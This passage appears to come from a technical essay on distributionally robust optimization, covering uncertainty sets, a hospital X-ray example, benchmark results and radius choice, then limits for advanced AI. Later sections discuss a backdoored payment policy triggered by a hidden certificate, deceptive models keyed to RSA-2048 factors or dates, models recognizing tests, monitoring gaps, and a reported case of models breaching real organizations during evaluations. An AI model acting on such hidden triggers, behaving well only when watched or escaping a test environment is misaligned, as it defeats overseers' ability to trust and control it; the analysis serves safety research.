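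| Trained adversary | Whatever its network can express | Everything else | Only if it moves or generates inputs | Network, penalty, training settings | None for the true worst case | Misses a harmful shift |

### A classifier moves to a new hospital

Suppose a hospital has trained a classifier to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a second hospital wants to use it. Half of the second hospital's patients are over 70, compared with a fifth at the first. Its scanner adds 0.02 to the brightness of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its radiologists also label 80 per cent of borderline images as pneumonia, compared with 30 per cent at the first hospital, and a tenth of all images are borderline. Taking each change alone, these are the smallest sets that contain it:

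| Set | Older patients | New scanner | New labelling practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square ball | Radius 0.28 | None | Radius 0.06 |
| CVaR | $\alpha=0.4$ | None | $\alpha=0.375$ |
| CVaR over inputs | $\alpha=0.4$ | None | None |
| Age groups | Any mix of ages | None | None |
| Wasserstein ball, labels fixed | Depends on how far apart the images are | Radius 20 | None |

Each CVaR value is the reciprocal of the largest factor by which the shift raises any probability. Older patients become 2.5 times as common, which gives $1/2.5=0.4$. Borderline images with a pneumonia label rise from 3 to 8 per cent of the data, a factor of 2.67, which gives 0.375. DORO's set contains the same shifts only if trimming spares the relevant images, and it may remove the borderline ones because they are likely to have high losses. Filling in the row for a trained adversary requires searching the adversary's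 parameters.

If the Wasserstein distance uses Euclidean distance between million-pixel images, with pixel values from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.02 moves an image by $\sqrt{10^6\times0.02^2}=20$. Blacking out a white patch of 20 by 20 pixels moves it just as far, so a ball large enough to cover a new scanner that brightens images this much also lets the adversary erase a small lesion and keep the label.

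If 5 per cent of the first hospital's images came from the new type of scanner, CVaR with $\alpha=0.05$ would include the case where every image comes from it, and so would a set that treats each type of scanner as a group. A few images from the new scanner can therefore matter more than the choice between divergences. No set can fix the labelling problem, because if the same image counts as pneumonia at one hospital and not at the other, no classifier that sees only the image can be right at both.

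### How much of a real shift comes from the labels

To find out which changes matter, a developer can decompose the drop in performance. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky compare the old distribution $P$ and the new one $Q$ on a shared distribution $S$, which concentrates on inputs common in both. Write $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ for the model's average loss at input $x$ before and after the change. Then

$$\mathbb E_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb E_P[R_P]=\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[R_P]-\mathbb E_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{labels given inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}$$

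Suppose the first hospital sees patients of types A and B equally often, and the second sees B and C equally often. The model's error rate is 5 per cent on A and 10 per cent on B at the first hospital, and 20 per cent on B and 30 per cent on C at the second, so the overall error rises from 7.5 to 25 per cent. Only type B occurs at both hospitals, so the three terms are 2.5 points for moving from the first hospital's mix to type B alone, 10 points for the higher error on type B, and 5 points for moving from type B alone to the second hospital's mix. The 10-point term comes from changes in labels given inputs and accounts for 57 per cent of the increase.

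Real data have too many kinds of input to count this way, so the method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and gives the most weight to cases the classifier can't place with confidence. Namkoong's 2024 slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, match each term to a remedy. If familiar inputs have become harder on average, reweighting the training data may help. If labels have changed, the developer needs new data or better features. If the inputs are new, someone has to label examples of them.

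Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to five datasets from the US census and traffic records. They chose seven cases to represent different kinds of shift. The figures are for their best XGBoost model, which combines many decision trees:

| Prediction task | Change | Accuracy drop (points) | Share from labels given inputs (%) |
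|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89 |
| Change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82 |
| Length of taxi ride | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62 |
| Severity of accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13 |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0 |

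The researchers constructed the last case by resampling, because changes in inputs rarely dominated in the natural ones. Among pairs of places or years with a drop of more than 8 points, changes in labels given inputs accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2 per cent. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 80 per cent and the number of such pairs as 169, but 169 is the total number of pairs in the study, and 87.2 per cent of 169 isn't a whole number. The percentages probably describe a smaller group, but both are large majorities.

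Missing features are the likely cause. English proficiency affects income differently in California and Puerto Rico, and the original dataset didn't record it. Adding it cut the accuracy drop from 10.3 to 2.1 points. It made no significant difference when the model was moved from California to South Dakota, so a developer has to know what differs in the particular place where the model will be used.

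The same may not hold for X-rays. Liu and colleagues expect the relationship between input and label to change less for images and text, where the input contains most of what determines the label, unless labelling is very noisy. A model that predicts disease from patient records is more exposed to such changes, because lifestyle and social conditions affect disease rates and often go unrecorded.

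### Robust methods against tree ensembles

The same study compared 22 algorithms over more than 86,000 model configurations. For each pair, the researchers tried 200 hyperparameter settings per algorithm and picked the best by validation on data from the original place. The DRO methods were group DRO, CVaR DRO and chi-square DRO, the last two with and without DORO's trimming. They did well in three of the seven cases (Hawaii, Bogotá and the constructed age shift) and worse in the others. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost were competitive in six. But the trees lost about as much accuracy under the shifts as other methods did, so their advantage probably comes from fitting the original data better.

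This comparison puts DRO at a disadvantage, since all the DRO methods trained neural networks, which often do worse than trees on tabular data. The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones, and the model class and the method of choosing hyperparameters mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius. An earlier comparison by Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, with more than 340,000 configurations, also found that tree-based models performed well on subgroups, even compared with methods designed for robustness or fairness.

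Namkoong's slides, which analyse 10,000 DRO models, suggest why. The worst-case distributions didn't match any real target distribution. Training tree ensembles on the worst distribution from a KL ball improved accuracy in the worst of 50 states but greatly reduced overall accuracy in the target states. A developer who cares only about the worst state might accept that, but the slides describe DRO as unreliable across tasks even by this standard.

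Restricting the adversary to a few variables that had shifted could help, but the results varied greatly with the choice of variables. This gives some support for modelling the shift, though a poor model of it may not help.

Other comparisons are more mixed:

- *Wild-Tab* (2023) tested ten methods for unfamiliar data on tabular regression, and ERM rivalled the best of them.
- *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) reports that its adaptive weighting method, ALSO, did best on most of 14 tabular datasets, against both AdamW, a standard optimizer, and earlier DRO methods. All the methods trained the same kind of network, which removes the problem of different model classes. But the datasets include some chosen for rare classes or extreme target values instead of a shift.
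- Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, report substantially higher worst-group accuracy on five benchmarks, with competitive average accuracy. They start from TabPFN, a network pretrained on many artificial tables, and use group DRO to adjust only 0.016 per cent of its parameters.

Kim and colleagues' result is encouraging because the method doesn't need group labels. It finds groups by clustering the network's internal representations within each class. In a simulation with two small groups, typically 23 per cent of a minority case's attention went to training examples from its own group without the adjustment, and 56 per cent with it. However, the method targets changes in group shares, and most of the shifts Liu and colleagues measured are of other kinds.

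Wen and Yang suspect that a KL ball did worse than their generative set in the electricity forecasts because it excludes new inputs, but they didn't test this explanation separately. For classification, the 15 tasks in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, including some from healthcare and education, would allow a broader test than census and traffic data.

### Choosing the radius

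With 10,000 records, a 95 per cent confidence interval requires a chi-square radius of 0.00019. Protecting every group with a share of at least 5 per cent requires a radius of 9.5, about 50,000 times as large, because only the group rule allows for a real shift. A developer who uses the group rule must still choose how small a group to protect, which is a judgment about fairness or risk that can't be derived from the data.

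The usual way to choose a hyperparameter is validation, but validation on unshifted data measures the very quantity that ERM minimizes. Let $R(\theta)$ be the expected loss on the training distribution and $\theta_r$ the model trained with radius $r$. With enough data,

$$R(\theta_0)\le R(\theta_r)\quad\text{for every } r$$

so if robustness costs any average accuracy, validation selects radius zero. In the earlier example with four training points, unshifted validation picks the ordinary model, whose average loss is 2.0, over the alternative with a constant loss of 2.2, even if a later shift will raise the ordinary model's loss to 2.6. Validation can still select a positive radius when the robust objective reduces overfitting, but then the radius says nothing about the size of a future shift.

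Liu and colleagues compared ways of choosing a model for the move from California to Puerto Rico. Choosing by accuracy on the worst subgroup in California, or by the smallest gap between subgroups, worked about as well as choosing by average accuracy. Choosing with labelled data from Puerto Rico substantially improved both DRO and tree ensembles. A hospital network could imitate this by holding out one hospital and tuning on it, which helps if the next hospital differs in similar ways. However, the new labels may be more useful for training. In the same study, adding 250 cases from Puerto Rico to the training data helped more when they came from the region of inputs where labels had changed most, such as college graduates in business and education, than when they were a random sample.

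A developer can plot each trained model's worst-case loss against the radius without any shifted data. For small chi-square radii $\rho$, the ordinary model's curve is $2+\sqrt{7\rho}$ and the alternative's stays at 2.2. They cross at $\rho\approx0.0057$, which corresponds to a group's share rising from 10 per cent to about 13 per cent. The developer then only has to judge whether a larger shift is likely, which is easier than choosing a radius. The plot doesn't show whether the set contains the kind of shift the model will face.

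Li and colleagues show that when the developer knows the size of the shift, it can serve directly as the Wasserstein radius, while knowing its direction may favour a different method, robust satisficing. This method accepts a slightly higher training loss, rather than fixing a radius, and then minimizes how fast the loss can grow as the distribution moves away from the training data.

In one example, every data point is $z=1$, the loss is $|1-xz|$, and the decision $x$ lies between 0 and 1. DRO with any radius below 1 returns $x=1$, the same as ERM, because the adversary can move the data either way. Robust satisficing with an accepted loss of 0.1 returns $x=0.9$. If $z$ rises to 1.2, the loss is 0.2 under DRO and 0.08 under satisficing. If $z$ falls to 0.8, the loss is still 0.2 under DRO but 0.28 under satisficing. Satisficing is attractive for a shop that expects demand to rise by an unknown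 amount, but riskier when demand could move in either direction.

### Smaller sets from more information

Several recent methods use extra information to rule out some of the changes that a large ball would include.

Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, lets the radius depend on circumstances. A network forecasts seven scenarios for the next day's returns on 20 stocks and also predicts a radius, which it learns to set near the 90 per cent quantile of its own forecast error. For a portfolio with weights $w$, the worst-case return is the forecast return minus the radius times $\|w\|_2$, so when forecasts are unreliable the method spreads money more evenly. Over 515 test days, the results were:

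| Method | Annualized return (%) | Average radius |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6.9 | None |
| Forecast without robustness | -25.2 | None |
| Wasserstein ball around past returns | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| Wasserstein ball around the forecast, fixed radius | 27.5 | 35.4 |
| Wasserstein ball around the forecast, learned radius | 26.3 | 24.3 |

Most of the gain comes from combining the forecast with a ball of any sensible size. The learned radius gave a slightly lower return than the fixed one but a slightly better worst month. It covered the actual error on 75.5 per cent of days, well below 90 per cent, because training also rewarded small radii and good returns. The radii are also hard to interpret. Daily returns rarely exceed a few per cent, so a penalty of 24 would force nearly equal weights under the published formula. The code presumably rescales the penalty. The method assumes that the signs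 that preceded large errors in the past, such as high volatility, will also precede the next one, but a new kind of crisis might not produce them.

Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the space of outcomes into regions and give each its own transport budget. Suppose half of the data lie in each of two regions. With a single budget of 0.1, the adversary can spend everything in one region and move its points by 0.2 on average. With budgets of 0.05 each, it can move the points in either region by only 0.1. The dual form has one price per region $A_k$ instead of one overall:

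$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{\sum_k\lambda_k r_k+\frac1n\sum_k\sum_{z_i\in A_k}\sup_z\big[\ell(z)-\lambda_k c(z,z_i)\big]\right\}$$

In return, the developer must choose the regions and know roughly how much change to expect in each. A hospital that replaces the scanner in only one department could give that department's images most of the budget. The paper's own argument is about sampling error, which should be spread fairly evenly when the data are uniform and plentiful. The paper chooses the budgets by simulation so that the uncertainty sets contain the true distribution at a chosen rate over a given class of distributions. It leaves finite-sample guarantees for later work.

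Fusion uses several data sources and keeps only the distributions compatible with all of them. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives the example of a small community hospital that has few records and can borrow data from a large medical centre with different patients. Each source gets an uncertainty set suited to the flaw in its data, such as a total variation ball for outliers and a Wasserstein ball for a shifted population. If one source puts the rate of a disease between 10 and 30 per cent and another between 25 and 45, the intersection is 25 to 30, while a set that encloses both runs from 10 to 45.

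Known exact methods for Wasserstein balls around samples consider every combination of one point from each source, which is a billion combinations for three sources of 1,000 points each. Even checking whether the sets overlap is NP-hard in general. The paper therefore derives an upper bound on the worst-case loss that splits into one problem per source, and proves it is tighter than bounds from averaging or enclosing the sources. In a test with noisy summary statistics, the bound roughly halved the excess loss compared with using a single source's set.

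Fusion assumes that every set contains the target distribution. If the true disease rate is 22 per cent, the second source's range is wrong and the intersection excludes the target, although the enclosing set would have included it. Adding sources also lowers confidence. If each of three sets contains the target with 95 per cent confidence, their intersection is in general guaranteed to contain it with only 85 per cent confidence, so each set has to be somewhat larger to keep the overall level at 95 per cent.

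## Limits for advanced AI systems

Other people can inspect a stated uncertainty set, argue that it leaves out a likely change, and check new data against it. If a hospital combines several sources and one source's range for a disease rate turns out to be wrong, the hospital can at least see which assumption failed, because someone wrote the range down. By contrast, a developer can use ERM without stating its assumption that the distribution won't change.

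Financial regulation offers a model for using uncertainty sets. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes a regulator who accepts a financial position if its expected gain isn't negative in the worst of a set of plausible stress scenarios. Suppose an AI product has an expected net benefit of 4 if its users resemble the testers, 1 if they are mostly elderly, and $-2$ if half of them are children. The product fails this test because of the third scenario. Since the set is stated, the company and the regulator can argue about whether that scenario is plausible, but the set may still be wrong.

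### Training against catastrophic failures

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that powerful AI systems need more than good average performance, because a single failure could cause irreversible damage. He would allow a model to make honest mistakes, but never to produce an output that a competent overseer would recognize as catastrophic. He considered three approaches: adversarial training, formal verification that no input leads to such an output, and tools for examining the model's internal workings.

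Adversarial training can miss failures no matter how long it runs. Christiano imagines a case where finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. With a thousand times more computing power, the search would find only about ten more failures, and the model may encounter many others outside training that the search never reaches.

Some dangerous situations are also impossible to write out in advance. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) develops Christiano's suggestion that the adversary should only have to describe them. For a description $a$, the training penalty is roughly

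$$\Pr(a\text{ occurs in use})\times\Pr(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid a)$$

If one conversation in a thousand involves a forged order from the company's board, and the model would act unacceptably in a fifth of those, the penalty is 0.0002. This penalty weights each situation by its probability, whereas an uncertainty set either includes a situation or excludes it. But Hubinger relies on an amplified version of the model itself, such as the model working with human help, to estimate both probabilities, so a deceptive model could corrupt its own oversight.

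Experiments have so far fallen well short of what Christiano demands. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested adversarial training on a classifier meant to block story continuations in which someone gets injured. The training roughly doubled the time hired attackers needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a search tool and from 20 to 44 without one. This is an improvement, but a system that someone can defeat within an hour isn't reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

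*Latent Adversarial Training* proposes letting the adversary alter the network's internal activations instead of its input. This could put the model into a state that no available text produces, such as one in which it treats a test as real. Researchers have since used the technique to make language models harder to manipulate into giving harmful answers. But an altered activation may not correspond to any possible input, so training may guard against states that never occur.

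### Agents that learn which set applies

A DRO developer fixes the uncertainty set before training. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents that instead consider many such sets and learn which of them describe the world. Diffractor presented the theory in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) and credits Vanessa Kosoy with almost all of the ideas. The theory starts from the fact that an agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains itself and other agents just as complex. The agent can still learn partial facts, such as that every second bit of a sequence is 0.

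Each hypothesis $M$ therefore gives every action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over what the agent will observe. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define its value by the maxmin rule:

$$V_M=\max_a\;\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\;\mathbb E_{o\sim\mu}[r(a,o)]$$

where $r(a,o)$ is the reward for action $a$ and observation $o$. The agent's regret after $T$ rounds is $T\,V_M$ minus its expected total reward, when the environment does the worst that $M$ permits.

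Most earlier work on robust reinforcement learning trains an agent in a simulator and uses a ball around the simulator's distributions as the uncertainty set. Appel and Kosoy need no simulator, and they let the adversary react to the agent's earlier actions. In one of their examples, a household robot, fixed distributions describe the movement of objects fairly well, but people may respond to the robot's earlier behaviour in ways that only a set of distributions can describe.

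Worst-case reasoning over several steps has a complication, which Diffractor illustrates with a coin. The agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In the environment called Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side shown and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails, and when the coin shows heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Saying "tails" when the coin shows tails is never worse, so only the answer to heads is in question:

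| Answer when the coin shows heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. Once the coin shows heads, either answer could earn 0, so an agent that considers only the remaining possibilities has no reason to stick to its plan. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by keeping the expected reward from the branch that didn't occur, which is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

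The theory is more developed than its implementations. Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds in two settings, so a hundred times more rounds cuts the bound on the average shortfall per round tenfold, but their algorithm isn't computationally efficient. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves this rate in one special case, where unknown linear equations constrain the average outcome of each action. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalizations are NP-hard, and call the result a small step toward solving alignment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. It had lower worst-case regret than classical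 agents, but handles only small problems in which the environment has no changing state.

Critics ask why an agent should plan for the worst case when that could be almost anything, including a stroke in the next few seconds. Defenders reply that the agent can learn a hypothesis that limits the probability of a stroke, and that it then assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses don't specify.

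A more technical criticism concerns environments that no hypothesis describes. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) begins with an ordinary learner. Suppose that action 0 incurs a loss of 1 per round, action 1 incurs none, and every environment the learner considers draws its observations independently. A policy could play action 0 for as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, then switch permanently to action 1. If both observations are equally likely, this adds only about 2 to the total loss on average, and not much more in any other environment in the class. But if the observations always alternate, the policy plays the wrong action forever.

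An infra-Bayesian learner could add the hypothesis that observations alternate, but its hypotheses will still omit other patterns. The post concludes that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak", although the theory might help researchers find better ones. The later regret bounds are stronger, but they still require at least one of the agent's hypotheses to be true.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

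Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want a guarantee that outsiders can check. Their proposal has three parts: a model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification. The proof may be a bound on the probability of harm. If the world model leaves some things open, it describes a set $\mathcal W$ of possible worlds, and the bound has to hold in all of them:

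$$\max_{w\in\mathcal W}\;\Pr{}_w(\text{harm})\le\epsilon$$

*Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (Bengio, 2023) describes a related aim, quantitative guarantees based on Bayesian posteriors. A posterior gives little weight to a world model that explains the evidence badly, but in worst-case optimization such a model can determine the result as long as it is in the uncertainty set.

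The main objection is that nobody knows how to write the specification or the world model for a general-purpose system. For a power grid controller, the specification can set measurable voltage limits and the world model can use known physical laws. An assistant that advises millions of people would need a definition of what harms them and a model of how they respond. The British research agency ARIA has funded work on the approach, but no such guarantee appears to exist for a general-purpose language model. I expect the first useful guarantees to cover narrow systems, or a narrow claim about a broad system, such as that it can't send data outside a given network.

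### Two policies with the same training loss

A plain divergence ball or tail loss has a more basic limit. Suppose an AI agent handles payments, and policy A refuses every transfer that the account's owner hasn't approved. Policy B does the same unless the request carries a certain kind of certificate, which no training example contains. The two policies act identically on every training input, so for any weights $q_i$,

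$$\sum_i q_i\,\ell(A;z_i)=\sum_i q_i\,\ell(B;z_i)$$

and the largest value over the weights is the same too. This holds for every support-preserving set at every radius, including CVaR, known groups and any trained adversary that only reweights. It holds even if B would empty the account in use.

ERM can't separate them either, so the outcome depends on the network and its training procedure. These may well favour A because it is simpler, but the robust objective gives no extra reason to expect this.

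A support-expanding set can separate A from B if it includes requests with the certificate. For a Wasserstein ball, adding a certificate must be a small enough change to fit within the radius, and the training loss must penalize obeying it. A generator would have to produce such certificates, which is unlikely if it has learned only from data without them. As with grey backgrounds, adding examples is simpler when the developer has already thought of the danger. The set is therefore most useful for dangers that are similar but not identical to known ones.

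### Failures too rare to sample

The same problem arises when the dangerous input is possible under the training distribution but very rare. If a model fails on one input in a million, the probability that 100,000 independent samples contain no failure is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}\approx e^{-0.1}\approx0.90$$

If a failure never appears in the training sample, the adversary cannot upweight it. For a failure that occurs once in a million requests, a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example requires about three million samples. A service with ten million requests a day would have about ten such failures daily.

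Reweighting helps once a failure is in the data. If one example in a million shows the failure, CVaR with $\alpha=0.001$ can raise that example's weight from one in a million to one in a thousand. But DORO would probably discard it as an outlier.

Hubinger calculates what a clean test record can show. Suppose that every failure rate is equally plausible beforehand, and that $m$ independent trials then go well. The probability of at least one failure in the next $n$ uses is

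$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

If all failure rates are assumed to be equally plausible beforehand, then after 100,000 trials without a failure, the probability of at least one failure is about 1 per cent over the next 1,000 uses, 50 per cent over the next 100,000, and 99 per cent over the next ten million. That assumption is pessimistic for a well-designed system, so the exact figures matter less than the general pattern that trials must far outnumber uses to keep this probability low. The calculation also assumes that uses resemble trials, which robust training tries to avoid assuming.

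### When the model changes its own data

A fixed uncertainty set surrounds data collected before the new model existed, but the model's release can change the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this performative prediction. They write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. Retraining on the latest data then gives

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}[\ell(\theta;Z)]$$

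Suppose a website publishes one estimate $\theta$ of house prices in a town, in thousands of dollars, and sellers respond so that the average price becomes $100+0.5\,\theta$. The average is 100 before any estimate is published. Publishing 100 raises it to 150, retraining and publishing 150 raises it to 175, and with further retraining it settles at 200. A Wasserstein-1 ball of radius 10 around the original data only allows average prices from 90 to 110, but publishing the first estimate moves the average by 50. If sellers raised prices by more than a dollar for each extra dollar in the estimate, retraining would never settle.

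The departure of badly served users, which Hashimoto and colleagues modelled, is another case, and one where worst-case training helped.

Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, let the uncertainty set move with the model:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,\hat{\mathcal D}(\theta))\le r}\;\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]$$

where $\hat{\mathcal D}(\theta)$ is the developer's forecast of how the data will respond. In the house example, a developer who thinks the response is 0.4 instead of 0.5 forecasts an average of 180 at an estimate of 200. A Wasserstein radius then only has to cover the error of 20. This is a large improvement when someone can forecast the response, as a website might from past estimates. It is much harder for an agent that writes software, sends messages and trades, because each action can change what other people and programs do next.

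Other agents may also respond to what they expect the system to do. Aryal and colleagues mention drivers who anticipate a self-driving car's driving style. They also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box. Their agent chose the better strategy, but it was told how the problem works, which a deployed system usually won't be.

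### Models that recognize a test

A capable model may behave well because it recognizes the signs of a test. If every training input has such signs, any distribution of inputs without them lies outside every support-preserving set, so the equal-loss argument applies here too. This problem is harder to fix than the one in the payment example because the model may be relying on differences that the developer hasn't noticed.

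Hubinger describes an extreme case in which a deceptive model could behave well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. Checking them takes a single multiplication, but no adversary could find them to build the test. Today's date would be a simpler signal for a model whose training data all come from before its release.

There is evidence of the milder form in current models. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that training against covert behaviour had made it much rarer in their tests. But the trained models also reasoned more often about being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness accounted for some of the improvement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that Apollo gave no formal assessment of that model after preliminary tests, because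 the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated. These findings show that good behaviour in a test can depend on the test being recognizable, in which case a low worst-case loss over test data is weak evidence of how a model will behave in use. They don't show that the models were planning to misbehave in use.

More realistic tests would help. If the model mistakes 2 per cent of the test cases for real use, CVaR with $\alpha=0.02$ covers a distribution in which every case looks like those. Records from actual use are better still, but they are available only after release.

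### Harm that the loss doesn't measure

The adversary raises the weight of cases with a high *measured* loss. Suppose the four losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 are annotators' ratings of a model's answers, with 0 the best, and the answer rated 0 is a convincing falsehood that would do great harm. ERM gives that answer a quarter of the weight. CVaR at $\alpha=1/2$ gives it none, so training does nothing to correct it. Robust training can therefore shift weight away from errors that people fail to notice, which may be the most serious errors of a system that knows more than its annotators.

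The guarantee has the same gap. Write the true harm as $\ell+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the part that the loss misses. Then

$$\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E_Q[\ell+\delta]\;\le\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]+\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E_Q[\delta]$$

Training lowers the first term on the right and leaves the second unknown. A larger radius makes the second term worse, because the adversary can concentrate on cases where the loss misses the most. A better overseer lowers $\delta$ directly, so improving the loss and choosing the set are separate tasks.

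### Checks outside the training objective

Developers can supplement a robust objective by using another model to generate test inputs. If the generator makes a dangerous kind of situation appear once in 1,000 inputs instead of once in a million, 100,000 samples will contain about a hundred examples of it. Generated inputs solve the sampling problem only for situations that the generator can produce and that the tested model doesn't recognize as artificial.

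Monitoring after release covers the real distribution, including changes that the system itself causes. Suppose a service has ten failures a day and reviewers examine a random 1 per cent of its requests. Even if they recognize every failure they see, they will find the first one after about ten days, when roughly a hundred have occurred. That delay is acceptable for wrong restaurant recommendations but not for failures that can't be undone. To prevent those, the monitor has to check every action before it takes effect and block the harmful ones.

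A safety case combines evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It lists the assumptions behind each step so that reviewers can challenge each one. A DRO result can support a single step, such as the claim that the error rate stays below 5 per cent as long as no age group's share more than doubles. Other steps would cover the loss, the monitor and the test environment.

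The assumption that a test environment is isolated can fail. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. A worst case computed over simulated targets would have left out this harm, because it assumes that the models can't reach anyone else. A safety case should therefore include a statement that the test environment is isolated, the name of the person who tried to connect from it to the outside, and a description of what will stop the test if a connection succeeds.
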